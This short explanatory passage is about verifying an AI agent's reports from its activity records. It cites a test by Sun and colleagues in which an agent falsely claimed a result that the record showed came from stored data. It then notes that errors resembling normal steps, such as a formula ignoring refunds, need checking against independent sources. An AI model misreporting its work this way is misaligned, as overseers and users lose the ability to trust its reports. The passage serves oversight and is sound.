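The record has to contain the details needed to check the agent's report. In the test of the outside service, Sun and colleagues could catch the false claim because the record showed that the response came from storage. If it had shown only that a response arrived, the agent's report would have looked correct.

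Even a detailed record won't draw attention to an error that looks like a normal step, such as the formula that ignored refunds in the club secretary's accounts. To catch such an error in the sales report, the manager would have to check the total against something the agent didn't produce, such as the month's invoices.
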